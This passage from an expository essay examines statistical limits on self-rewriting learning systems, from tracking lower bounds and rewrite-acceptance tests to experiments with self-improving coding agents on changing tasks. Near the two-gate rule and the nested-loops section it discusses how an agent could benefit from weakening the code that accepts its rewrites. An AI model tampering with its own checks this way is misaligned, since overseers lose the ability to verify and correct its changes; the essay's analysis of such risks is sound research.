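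Broader axioms that allow the target to move steadily, stop or turn are safer because they remain true when the target stops. But the machine then has to work out from noisy observations which of these is happening, and prove its rewrites under weaker assumptions. A velocity estimate helps if the target usually holds its course and hurts if it often turns. If the axioms allow both but don't specify how likely each is, the machine may be unable to prove that adding or removing the estimate is useful, in which case it keeps its current program.

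### A self-rewriting program is one learner

The main argument against escape applies to every self-rewriting program, whether or not it proves anything:

1. At any moment, the program's state consists of its code, its memory and its learning rule, including the code it uses to rewrite itself.
2. Its next state depends only on its current state, its latest observation and any random numbers it draws.
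3. The same is true of every earlier step, so the current state depends only on the initial program, the past observations and the random numbers.
4. The program's estimates come from its state. One rule, fixed at the start, therefore turns past observations and random numbers into estimates, however often the code changes.
5. Khodadadian's lower bound covers every such rule. With the same noise, the same number of readings per round and the same drift budget, no rewriting can bring the worst-case error below the bound.

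For example, a program might use a step size of 0.05 for its first 50 observations and then rewrite it to 0.31 if most of its errors have been in the same direction. A fixed program with an "if" statement would do exactly the same. If the rewriting code also changes, an equivalent fixed program still exists, but it is far more complicated. This is also true of the Gödel machine, which can modify all its software, because Schmidhuber specifies that the hardware computes each new state from the previous state and the environment by a fixed function.

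Random choices don't help either. For any given sequence of random numbers, the program follows a single deterministic rule. Khodadadian's proof shows that each such rule does badly on average over the same set of targets, so a random mixture of them does too.

The argument doesn't depend on computing power, so it holds even for an infinitely fast program. Khodadadian's bound covers only a target on a line with bell-curve noise, but the argument's first four steps also apply to other lower bounds that hold for every learner, such as Mazzetto and Upfal's for drifting probabilities.

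The argument shows that some fixed program would do as well as the self-rewriting one, but it doesn't show that anyone could write that program in advance. If an engineer doesn't know how fast the target will drift or which patterns it will follow, self-modification may be the practical way to find a good rule.

### Getting down to the floor

A poor learner can improve a great deal without any new evidence. In the steady-drift example, where the target moves 0.1 per step and the noise variance is 1, a learner with a step size of 0.01 has a mean squared error of about 100. With the same observations, a step size of 0.31 reduces the error to 0.29.

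Khodadadian shows that a learner can come close to the best step size without knowing the drift rate or the noise level. His method runs several trackers side by side, with step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and averages their estimates. After each round, it gets an extra reading of the target, which must be right on average, and shifts weight towards the trackers that came closest to it. Its total squared error over T rounds is at most that of the best tracker plus

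8B² ln(J + 1)

where J + 1 is the number of trackers and B is the radius of a region known to contain the target. For 1,000 rounds, the method needs 11 trackers and the penalty is about 0.019B² per round. For a million rounds, it needs 21 trackers and the penalty is only about 0.00002B² per round.

The effective learning rule changes with experience, but this isn't self-modification because the designer fixes the whole scheme in advance. Over a long run, a program that rewrote its own step size to one of these values and kept it could do little better than the scheme. Rewriting can help more when the best rule isn't on the designer's list.

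AI systems can already find such rules for some problems. In *LongTails*, Tyurin, Pham and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search for better optimisation algorithms. For each problem, they fixed the class of functions, the information an algorithm may use and the accuracy it must reach. The agents then looked for algorithms that needed fewer queries, and a computer checked their proofs. Tyurin and colleagues count more than 100 new results, though they judged novelty partly from AI-written reviews.

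One result concerns finding the lowest point of a function whose curvature may increase with its slope. An earlier method that used only slopes needed on the order of L₁R queries, where R limits the starting distance from the lowest point and L₁ sets how fast the curvature can grow with the slope. The agents found a method that needs only on the order of (L₁R)^(2/3). Both counts leave out logarithms and terms that the two bounds share. If L₁R is 1,000, the remaining term falls from 1,000 to 100. Their method estimates the local curvature from the slope and takes smaller steps where the curvature is high.

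The functions in this example don't move, and the agents improved optimisation algorithms rather than themselves. But a similar saving in queries could matter for a target that jumps and then stays still for a while. If a learner can make 500 queries between jumps, a method that needs 1,000 never reaches the target, while one that needs 100 reaches it with four-fifths of the interval left.

The framework uses the same logic as the argument about self-rewriting programs. An algorithm counts as a solution only if a constructor that doesn't know the hidden function can produce it. The algorithm may adapt to the replies it receives, but it can't start with knowledge it has no way to obtain.

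### Lowering the floor

A system can go below its old floor by changing the conditions. When the target moves a distance Δ per round, Khodadadian's floor on the squared error per round grows as

(Δτσ²/q)^(2/3)

where σ² is the noise variance, τ measures how long errors persist, and q is the number of independent readings per round. Since all four quantities enter in the same way, changing any one of them by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, halves the floor:

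| Change that halves the squared error | Where it could come from |
|---|---|
| 2.8 times as many independent readings per round | More sensors, or copies of the system that share what they see |
| 2.8 times less noise variance | A better sensor, or clearer markings in the environment |
| 2.8 times smaller τ | Sensors that make mistakes for different reasons |
| A target that moves 2.8 times more slowly | Action that stabilises the environment |

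Smaller changes can also halve the squared error when combined, such as twice as many readings and a target that moves 30% more slowly. However, the formula applies only within a certain range. A learner that must estimate before it sees the latest readings is still wrong by the target's latest unpredictable movement, however good its sensors are.

New sensors are the most direct improvement. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a self-driving car that makes up for poor vision with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It also describes how a warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow lines or barcodes on the floor. The lidar adds readings, and the barcodes make each reading more reliable. An AI agent could similarly connect itself to a second data feed, but it would gain little new information if both feeds copied the same faulty source.

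Sometimes a system has access to more evidence than it uses, as some agents did in the AdaExploreBench tests. An agent that rewrote its testing habits could move closer to the existing error floor without a new source of data, provided it chose informative tests. Schmidhuber suggests that a Gödel machine might likewise prove that it should run more experiments to learn about its environment.

Faster hardware supplies more evidence only if processing speed was the limit. If a camera delivers eight frames per second and the system can process only one, a computer eight times as fast gives it eight times as many readings. If the frames have independent errors, this halves the typical distance to the target. If the system already processes every frame, a faster computer doesn't increase q, though it may shorten the delay before the system acts.

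Building hardware also takes time. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year life that spends ten years building a faster computer. If it earns nothing during those ten years, it has to earn at least 11% more per year in the remaining 90 to break even. To prove that the computer is worth building, the machine needs axioms about how the environment will behave for the rest of its life, which are hard to justify in a world that changes unpredictably.

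A fixed learner with the same new sensors or slower target would have the same lower error floor. So the improvement comes from the new conditions, and self-modification matters if it is how the system obtains them. An agent that writes itself a tool for collecting better data escapes its old floor in this sense.

### Structure in the target

Another objection is that real targets are seldom the worst in their class. But the lower bound doesn't depend on a target chosen to defeat the program. If a coin toss sets the direction of each triangle in Khodadadian's proof, every program does badly on average. Many real changes are more regular than coin tosses, though. Electricity demand follows daily and yearly cycles, and software usually changes in releases.

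A program that can change its own representation may find a regularity that its designers didn't foresee. It then has an easier problem with a lower error floor, as a learner does when it can use the fact that its target moves in a straight line. If the regularity ends, the program loses its advantage and may do worse than before.

### Data as the ceiling on self-improvement

Some critics of rapid self-improvement think that data limit it much more tightly than these bounds suggest. The forum essay *Limits to Learning* argues that data fundamentally limit intelligence in both brains and machines. According to the essay, humans outperform other apes mainly because they imitate one another and so inherit thousands of years of trial and error. It compares a model's size to thinking and its training data to observation, and argues that extra thinking soon brings diminishing returns if the data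 stay the same. The essay also argues that an agent would have to learn by trial and error how to modify itself, and that its errors would often be fatal.

The essay has some historical support. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, an early program that modified its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on a human user, who interpreted its results and removed unproductive rules. The program could generate changes but couldn't reliably identify the good ones.

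The essay makes an exception for Go, where AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience within days because self-play gave it almost unlimited data. This exception is broader than the essay suggests. The rules of Go determine the winner regardless of the program's own evaluation, and a proof checker or test suite can provide similarly independent feedback. Tyurin and colleagues' agents improved on published results without collecting any data from the physical world.

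But such feedback provides little information about changes outside the simulation. If a Go tournament adopted a new scoring rule without telling the program, a million more practice games under the old rule wouldn't reveal it. For a target that drifts unpredictably in the outside world, the essay's central claim is consistent with the lower bound, since neither more thinking nor better code can replace the missing observations.

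The essay's account of how scarce data must be is less convincing. It argues that a single agent can hardly gather enough experience to become much more capable than the culture around it, but it also says that groups of agents learn much more effectively and that AI systems are easy to copy. Eight copies that take independent readings of the same target and share them could halve the distance to it. A mistake in self-modification also doesn't have to be fatal if the system keeps a working copy of its old code.

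A commenter on the essay objects that some people use what they have learned much better than others. The essay's author replies that a larger model or a higher IQ extracts more from the same data, but with diminishing returns. Both points fit the tracking models. Better code cut the squared error from 100 to 0.29 in the steady-drift example, but further code changes would eventually stop helping against a target that turns unpredictably.

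### Small advantages and formal limits

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues that we can usually infer little from formal limits about what AI systems can achieve. The essay responds to writers such as Ramez Naam, who argued that many real problems become so much harder as they grow that extra intelligence would bring an AI only small gains. It is about limits on computing, but most of its replies can also be tested against limits set by data.

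One reply is that worst-case results often don't matter in practice. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is extremely hard in the worst case, but people have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities and a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest. The same reply applies to limits on data when the target has some structure that a learner can exploit.

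The route through 1.9 million cities also shows how much easier a problem can become if an approximate answer is enough. This reply doesn't help against the error floor, which already limits how good an approximation can be. Two more of Gwern's replies, faster computers and more efficient code, help only if the learner isn't yet making full use of its observations. Changing the problem helps more, as the barcodes on the warehouse floor show.

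Gwern's most important reply is that small advantages can have large effects. In 2016, the ratings of the chess program Komodo and of Magnus Carlsen at his peak implied that Komodo would score about 94% per game against him and have about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

The same thing can happen between two systems that track one target. Suppose one has a typical error 10% smaller than the other's, and all their errors are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. The better system is closer to the target in only 53% of rounds, but over 1,000 rounds it has about a 98% chance of being closer more often than its rival. If the two are traders and the closer one profits in each round, a small improvement in accuracy decides who wins, even though both remain far from the target.

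An error floor therefore limits a system's accuracy, but not how much it can gain from being slightly more accurate than its competitors. Gwern accepts that limits exist and says that a serious estimate of them would have to connect how efficiently a system uses data to its performance on real tasks, and then connect that performance to economic, military or social outcomes. The lower bounds for drifting targets supply only part of the first step.

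## The time and evidence needed to choose a rewrite

A program that rewrites itself has to learn how to do its task and also which rewrites to keep. Learning which rewrites to keep is usually slower, because judging a rewrite takes many attempts at the task, and the task may change before the program has made enough of them.

### How many trials a comparison takes

Suppose a program solves 50% of its tasks and a rewrite would raise this to 55%. To find out, the program tries each version on its own random sample of tasks. By convention, the test should find a difference only 5% of the time if the versions are equally good (5% significance), and should detect a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time (80% power). If the success rates are p and q, the number of trials each version needs is about

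7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Distinguishing a 55% rate from a 50% rate takes about 1,560 trials per version, while distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 385. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

If the tasks change every 1,000 trials, the program can confirm the larger gain in time. The test takes 770 trials across both versions, leaving 230 in which to use the better one. Confirming the smaller gain would take 3,120 trials. If the program spent all 1,000 on the test, it would detect that gain only 35% of the time, and the tasks would change before it could use the better version.

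The program can choose a version before the difference is statistically significant. If it tries each version 250 times and keeps whichever did better, it picks the 55% version 87% of the time and still has 500 trials left. This works well if the rewrite is a real improvement, but if most rewrites make no difference, the program will also adopt about half of the useless ones.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) shows how quickly such mistakes add up. A language model proposed changes to the instructions of small agents that solve school maths problems, and each agent kept every change that raised its score on the same 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, the agents adopted an average of 13 to 21 changes per run. On a separate set of 120 problems, 72% to 100% of these changes did not improve accuracy, and the weakest agent lost about 5 percentage points.

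### Testing both versions on the same tasks

A program needs fewer trials if it runs both versions on the same tasks. *SAGE* (2026) explains that this keeps differences in task difficulty from distorting the comparison. Only tasks on which the two versions get different results then affect the comparison. If only the rewrite solves 10% of all tasks, and only the old version solves another 5%, about 470 tasks are enough to confirm the 5-point gain. Running both versions on those tasks takes 940 runs instead of 3,120, which just fits between two changes.

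The number of tasks that pairing saves depends on how similar the two versions are. If the rewrite alone solves 6% of all tasks and the old version alone solves 1%, about 220 tasks are enough. If the two versions' successes are unrelated, pairing saves nothing. Pairing also requires tasks that can be repeated, so it works for an agent that repairs code but not for one that negotiates with a customer.

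A sequential test saves further trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. ZayxShawn's test works like a series of bets. The program starts with a stake of 1. Whenever its old and new versions get different results on a task, the stake grows by half if the new version succeeded and shrinks by half if the old one did. The program adopts the rewrite once the stake reaches 20, and eight wins in a row from the start are enough to get there. If the rewrite is no better than the old version, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

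In a second experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal raised accuracy by 57 or 74 points, depending on the model. The betting test found this improvement in every run and needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the rule of keeping every change that raised the score. But such a large gain is easy to detect. With a milder instruction, whose removal was worth 18 points, accuracy rose by only 14 points on average under the betting test.

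The test can miss small improvements. With bets of half the stake, the stake tends to grow only if the new version wins at least 63% of the tasks on which the two versions' results differ. If the new version solves 55% of tasks, the old one solves 50%, and their successes are unrelated, the new version wins only 55% of the tasks on which they differ. Its stake then tends to shrink, so the program will usually reject a real improvement. Betting a tenth of the stake avoids this, but the test then typically takes about 1,200 tasks.

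Gains of this size occur in practice. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent that edits itself overnight made an edit that raised its success rate on held-out tasks from 41.6% to 45.2%. Without pairing, confirming such a gain at the usual standard takes about 3,000 trials per version. The agent kept only one edit in four nights. On two of the other nights it found nothing worth confirming, and on the remaining night its candidate edit showed no gain.

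### Reusing the same test

ZayxShawn's 5% limit applies to each rewrite separately, so an agent that tests 100 useless rewrites may adopt up to five of them on average. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests that share a fixed error budget, which keeps the chance of accepting any useless rewrite during the whole run below a chosen level. A smaller budget per test means fewer wrong acceptances, but the program then needs more trials or misses more real improvements.

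Reusing the same test tasks creates another problem. If a program sees its score on each task, later rewrites can exploit quirks of those particular tasks. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, address this by telling the program only whether it may adopt a rewrite. They then divide the error budget among all the sequences of decisions that could have led to the current test. Their smallest reliably detectable gain is about

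√(2dL/n)

where n is the number of test tasks, d is the share on which the two versions get different results, and L grows as the error budget for the test shrinks. Suppose the program tests eight rewrites per round on 2,000 tasks, with an overall error limit of 5% and d = 15%. The smallest detectable gain is then 3.3 points in the first round, and 7.4 points in the hundredth round if the program has adopted three rewrites by then.

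Sun and colleagues tried this on a program that classifies types of forest cover, with a language model proposing the changes. Over 30 runs of 200 rounds, a method that adopted the best-scoring rewrite whenever it beat the current version made 75 adoptions that brought no improvement, while their method made none. Both methods still improved the program by about 7 points, so the false adoptions did little lasting harm here. A stricter test that divided the error budget evenly gained only 2.4 points because it rejected too many real improvements.

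The guarantee holds only for the kind of tasks in the test set. If the tasks change, the program needs a new test set, and rewrites that passed the old test may no longer be improvements.

### Combining versions instead of choosing one

Choosing is much cheaper if the program can score every version at every step. In Khodadadian's method for combining trackers with different step sizes, described earlier, one extra reading of the target per round scores them all. The method then multiplies each tracker's weight by

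e^(−s/(8B²))

where s is the squared distance between the tracker's estimate and the reading, and B is again the radius of the region known to contain the target.

Suppose B = 1 and two trackers have mean squared errors of 0.1 and 0.3. After 100 rounds, the better tracker typically has about 12 times the weight of the other, and the program hasn't had to choose between them. Noise in the readings doesn't favour either tracker, because it raises both scores equally on average.

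The method's penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of trackers, so running 88 trackers instead of 11 less than doubles it. By contrast, testing eight times as many rewrites on separate samples would take eight times as many trials.

The extra readings are a substantial requirement. Each one must be right on average, lie within the known region, and be independent of the observations that update the trackers. Each tracker may also need its own query, because it queries the map at its own current estimate. Khodadadian points out that a simple tracker could follow the target using the extra readings alone. The combined method has a better guarantee than that tracker only if the ordinary queries are accurate enough relative to the extra readings. He also notes that when the target is a single number, an earlier method by Baby and Wang adapts without separate readings.

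Combining trackers can also add its own lag. The guarantee is relative to the best single step size for the whole run, but the best step size may change during the run. If the better tracker in the example leads for 1,000 rounds and conditions then reverse, the other needs about 1,000 more rounds to regain equal weight.

A self-rewriting agent often can't score all its versions at once. If it tries one way of handling a customer, it doesn't see how that customer would have responded to another. In such cases, it has to divide its trials among the versions, as in the earlier comparison.

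### Mutation rates that evolve

Evolution also has to select a way of adapting. A population needs mutants to follow a moving fitness peak, but most mutations do harm. Nilsson and Snoad, in *Optimal Mutation Rates in Dynamic Environments*, calculate the rate at which a strain grows fastest in the long run. If the peak moves k letters away every τ generations, and a string on the peak replicates σ times as fast as others, the best rate is about

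k/(στ) mutations per genome per generation

The rate doesn't depend on the genome's length, provided the genome is long. Nilsson and Snoad point out that microbes with DNA genomes of very different lengths have similar rates, between 0.0025 and 0.0046 mutations per genome. The formula gives this range if σ = 2 and the environment changes every 110 to 200 generations. But no one has measured these values for the microbes, so the match is only suggestive.

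A simulation tested the theory with 10,000 strings of 25 letters under a peak of height 5 that moved one letter every two generations. The population started with many different mutation rates, which offspring inherited unchanged. Strains with rates near the predicted optimum of 0.445% per letter needed about 800 generations to take over, during which the peak moved about 400 times. Selection for a good mutation rate is slow because it acts indirectly, through the success of the strings that the rate helps produce.

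When the mutation rate could mutate, the population's average rate wandered around the optimum without settling. Nilsson and Snoad explain that selection is too weak near the optimum to hold the rate there. By their model, a strain whose rate is 20% too high falls behind the best strain by only about 1.5% each time the peak moves, so its share relative to the best strain takes about 45 moves to halve. The average rate also spent more time above the optimum than below it, because a strain with too low a rate has very few mutants and may have none on the new peak.

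Such variation can be useful when conditions change. In *Growth rate-dependent mutations and phenotypic switching facilitate rapid adaptation*, simulated populations adapted faster after each of two environmental shifts when their strategies kept fluctuating. In *The variability of evolvability*, some simulated populations facing two alternating environments got faster at switching between them. Others found solutions that worked reasonably well in both, so they had less need to switch.

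### Choosing too well for the present

Even an accurate choice can turn out badly if the environment then changes. In *Choosing Fitness-Enhancing Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments*, Xue, Costopoulos and Guichard (2011) study animals that can tell which new behaviours would suit their present surroundings but can't foresee how those surroundings will change. They call this directed innovation, in contrast to blind mutation.

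In their simplest example, the environment repeats the values 0, 1, 2, −1. An accurate agent can move its behaviour by 1 per step towards the current value, and a less accurate agent by 0.5:

| Environment | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate agent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Its distance from the environment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Less accurate agent | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Its distance from the environment | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

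Fitness at distance g is 1/(g^c + 1), so a larger c lowers fitness more when errors are large. Because fitness multiplies over time, one very bad step can outweigh several good ones. With c = 4, the accurate agent's fitness over the cycle is 0.059 and the less accurate agent's is 0.078. The accurate agent does better only if c is below about 3.24.

Xue and colleagues found the same effect in simulations where 10,000 agents lived, died and passed on their behaviour. The agents evolved intermediate accuracy when large errors did them enough harm. The researchers also used 400,000 years of temperatures from an Antarctic ice core, in which long periods of cooling end in rapid warming. Accuracy rose during the slow cooling and fell after each rapid warming.

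For a self-modifying program, the result depends on how its gains and losses combine. If the fitness values in the example were added instead of multiplied, the accurate agent would do better for every value of c. A program that can recover from occasional bad days should therefore adapt more closely to the present than one that a single bad day could shut down. Xue and colleagues also assume that agents can't forecast the environment, reuse old behaviours or keep up with the environment's fastest changes. A program could avoid much of the damage by saving its earlier versions, if it detects a reversal in time to restore the right one.

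### Bounded capacity and the two-gate rule

Rewrites can also change how much evidence a program needs. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang and colleagues divide self-modification into five "axes". Four match levels described earlier: the learning rule, the representation, the architecture and the selection procedure. The fifth, the "substrate", is the kind of machine and memory the agent runs on.

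Their main theorem concerns every predictor an agent could reach by rewriting itself under its own decision rule. The agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if this whole collection has a finite VC dimension, the measure of capacity used earlier for classifiers. Under this guarantee, some fixed number of examples is enough to get close to the best predictor in the collection, whatever distribution the examples come from.

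An agent can overfit even if its capacity is limited at each moment. For example, an agent that holds only one fixed predictor at a time has no capacity to fit data with it. But if the agent can replace that predictor with any other, it can keep switching until one matches its examples by chance.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that classifies points on a line by whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. A polynomial of degree k can change sign k times, so it can label k + 1 points in any way. The agent's capacity stays the same if it only switches between methods of fitting a polynomial of fixed degree, but can grow without limit if it raises the degree whenever this improves the fit. With 20 examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit every label even if the labels were assigned by coin toss, but it will then be right only half the time on new examples.

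To prevent this, Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a rewrite only if it passes two "gates":

1. The new version's error on separate validation examples must be lower by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having.
2. Every predictor that the new version could choose must belong to a family whose VC dimension is at most K. The designer fixes this family before the agent sees the validation examples.

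With high probability, each accepted rewrite then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest possible error is 10%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 rewrites. It can reuse the same validation examples for all of them because ε applies to every predictor in the family at once.

This protection requires many validation examples. Leaving out a constant, ε is √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For K = 10 and δ = 5%, guaranteeing a 1-point improvement from a measured gain of 5 points takes about 32,500 examples. Comparing two fixed versions takes far fewer because the guarantee doesn't have to cover every rewrite the agent might propose.

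Like the theorem, the two-gate rule assumes that all data come from one unchanging distribution. Wang and colleagues say that changing data would require different proofs with explicit assumptions about the drift, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference that they do not prove. If the distribution drifts, old validation examples become misleading, so ε should include a term for drift as well as chance. In the earlier window calculation, the smallest value of this combined error is about 0.19 for K = 10 and a drift of 0.0001 per example. Under worst-case drift, the first gate would therefore reject any rewrite with a measured gain below about 38 points.

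An agent whose capacity grows without bound loses the theorem's guarantee, but it may still learn well in practice if its data have a favourable structure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better than worst-case theory predicts.

The rule also depends on the agent not tampering with the gates. An agent that can edit the code for accepting rewrites may benefit in the short term from weakening it. The gates therefore need protection, either from outside the agent or from another gate that checks changes to them. Wang and colleagues say they haven't fully solved this problem, because the second gate would need protection too.

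### Nested learning loops

One way to protect the criterion is to keep it in a separate, slower process. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as a fast inner loop nested in a slow outer one. The inner loop learns from plentiful but possibly misleading feedback, and the outer loop evaluates the inner one by what ultimately matters, such as survival. For example, a company can manage its staff by any internal targets, but it eventually goes bankrupt if those targets don't lead to profits.

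The outer loop is slow because its feedback contains little information. Bankruptcy is a single yes-or-no result that follows from perhaps billions of decisions, and it doesn't show which of them were wrong. The inner loop gets feedback on individual decisions, so it learns much faster, but it may learn the wrong thing.

Researchers at DeepMind used both loops to train agents to play capture the flag in a video game. In the inner loop, agents learned from points they earned during each match for events such as capturing a flag. An agent could collect many points and still lose, so the outer loop compared 30 agents by the matches they won. It replaced weaker agents with altered copies of better ones, changing settings such as how much each kind of point counted in an agent's training.

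Nesting one learning loop inside another multiplies the number of trials. Suppose an inner learner makes 100 attempts at each new task, and the outer loop records only whether the learner has mastered the task by the end. Confirming that a new learning rule raises the share of tasks mastered from 50% to 60% takes 770 tasks, or 77,000 attempts.

The tasks can change many times during those attempts without invalidating the comparison, as long as the way they change stays the same. Gwern gives the example of a T-shaped maze in which the reward occasionally switches sides. A network with a memory can learn to try the other side after a few failures. The outer loop needs many switches to find this rule, but the inner loop can then respond to each new switch within a few attempts. If the pattern of switching changes, say from rare to frequent, the outer loop has to learn again, slowly.

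An outer loop can correct a bad inner criterion only if failure has consequences and successful versions can spread. Gwern argues that companies improve slowly because they can't copy themselves accurately, and a large one can take decades to fail. Programs can copy themselves exactly, so selection among them can work much faster. But if a program can also rewrite the outer loop's criterion, the system has no way left to detect that the inner loop has gone wrong.

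## Experiments with self-modifying agents on changing tasks

Existing programs that rewrite their own code rely on tests instead of the Gödel machine's proofs, because in practice nobody can prove that a change to a language-model agent will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a well-known example. Their program is a coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files, so improving itself is one more coding task. It works in rounds:

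1. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the original one.
2. It picks a parent from the archive at random. A high score raises an agent's chance and a large number of offspring lowers it, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent examines its own test logs and proposes a new feature, such as a better editing tool.
4. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
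5. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents helps because a feature that lowers the score now may make a later improvement possible. Over 80 rounds, the system raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. It did worse when the original agent made all the edits, and also when each agent could build only on the latest version. The language model's weights never changed, so the gains came from the harness.

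SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. These flaws cast more doubt on the final score of 50% than on the improvement, because the same model was scored with the same kind of tests before and after.

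The benchmark tasks never changed, so the experiment doesn't test how well the system tracks changing tasks. If the tasks had changed, the scores in the archive would have gone out of date, and the system would have chosen parents by how well they performed on the old tasks. To avoid this, it would have to retest the archive after each change, which would take longer as the archive grew.

### Editing the procedure that proposes edits

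The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the procedure that turns test logs into proposals, which its designers wrote for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues made that procedure editable. On Polyglot, the new system rose from 8.4% to 26.7% and did about as well as the old one. The difference was larger outside coding. When predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the new system went from 0% to 71% correct, while the old one stayed at 0% unless someone adapted it to the task by hand. It then reached 59%, and the remaining 12-point difference could be due to chance.

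The starting score of 0% exaggerates the improvement. The original agent failed because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the correct format.

One of the experiments does involve a change of task. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot, and moved them to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They then froze each agent's improvement procedure and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader:

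| What came from the earlier tasks | Gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The part that solves tasks | 10 points |
| The part that proposes improvements | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The system had learned general ways to improve. For example, it had written a tool to record which changes helped and a memory to store its conclusions. After a sudden change of task, such an agent recovers faster than one that starts from scratch.

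Earlier experience seems to give agents mainly a head start. When the improvement procedure could keep changing over 200 rounds, agents with earlier experience reached 64% and agents without it reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. The task changed only once. If it had changed again after ten rounds, the head start might have mattered much more, or ten rounds might have been too few for either group to adapt.

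Later systems mostly try to find better edits with less testing. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants to guide the search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its failures on several tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another line. Their system raised one open-weight model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%.

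They explain the benefit with a model in which an agent, like a string of letters in the quasispecies model, consists of L components, d of which are wrong. The agent solves a task only if all k components that the task needs are right. With L = 20, d = 5 and k = 3, it succeeds with probability (15/20)³, or about 42%. After one failure, any of the three components the task needs could be wrong. If a second failed task shares only one component with the first, and both failures have the same cause, the shared component must be the wrong one. The model assumes that the perfect agent never changes. If it did, the archive would also contain failures caused by components that have since become right.

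### Four streams of changing tasks

In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested self-evolving agents on changing tasks. Every agent used the same frozen language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and started with the same simple harness. Each agent then worked through a stream of tasks in blocks of 50, learning after each task only whether it had succeeded. Nobody told the agents that the tasks would change or when a new block began.

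| Type of drift | Order of the blocks | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Databases on motor racing, a programming forum and thrombosis | The subject of the questions |
| Workflow | Requests with missing details, then complete requests | Whether the agent should ask before acting |
| Domain | Simulated science experiments, complete requests, the racing database | The environment and the available actions |
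| Compound | Forum database, racing database, requests with missing details, complete requests | All of these in turn |

The researchers compared three methods. ReasoningBank writes a short lesson after each task and does not change the main prompt. For each new task, it retrieves the lesson from the task with the most similar wording. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the prompt, which the agent reads before every task. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the memory files and the program that runs the agent, and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on some of the current tasks.

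At the end of each block, Chen and colleagues froze the harness and tested it on separate tasks from every group in the stream. They compared the results with those of the original harness, which never evolved. The first five rows of the table give the gain at the end of the stream, in percentage points, averaged over all the groups:

| | Original harness | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
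| Topic drift | 52.5% | +0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Workflow drift | 65.5% | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| Domain drift | 69.6% | +2.6 | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| Compound drift | 60.4% | +2.8 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| Average | 62.0% | +2.5 | +3.7 | +1.4 |
| Gain on a group just after its own block | | +3.3 | +6.2 | +2.2 |
| Interference and forgetting | | −1.9 | −4.3 | −2.1 |

Self-evolution helped in most cases, but the gains were small. Some of them could be noise, since the original harness scored 77.1% on complete requests in one stream and 79.2% in another.

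The last row adds forgetting to interference. Interference is a drop below the original harness on tasks the agent hasn't practised yet. For example, after 50 science experiments, and before seeing any complete requests, GEPA's agent scored 5.5 points below the original harness on them. Forgetting could be more severe. On requests with missing details, GEPA's agent gained 15.5 points during the block but kept only 2.5 of them after the next block.

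Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods trade stability for plasticity, because the ones that learned more also lost more. This may be partly because an agent that gains more has more to lose, but some losses were larger than the gains. Under topic drift, for example, GEPA's agent gained 7.5 points on the racing database but ended 2 points below the original harness. Meta-Harness doesn't fit the pattern on average, because it learned less than ReasoningBank and lost slightly more. It looked stable in two streams because it rejected at least half of the proposed edits. When the researchers made it accept the best proposal each time, its losses under workflow drift grew from 0.5 to 5.5 points.

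### Why the agents lost ground

GEPA's losses come from using one text for all tasks. In the compound stream, the agent wrote seven sections of database advice, totaling about 3,400 characters. When requests with missing details arrived, it condensed them into one section of about 1,000 characters. Its gain on the racing database fell from 4 points to zero by the end of the stream. Under domain drift, by contrast, it happened to add new sections and keep the old ones, and it forgot nothing.

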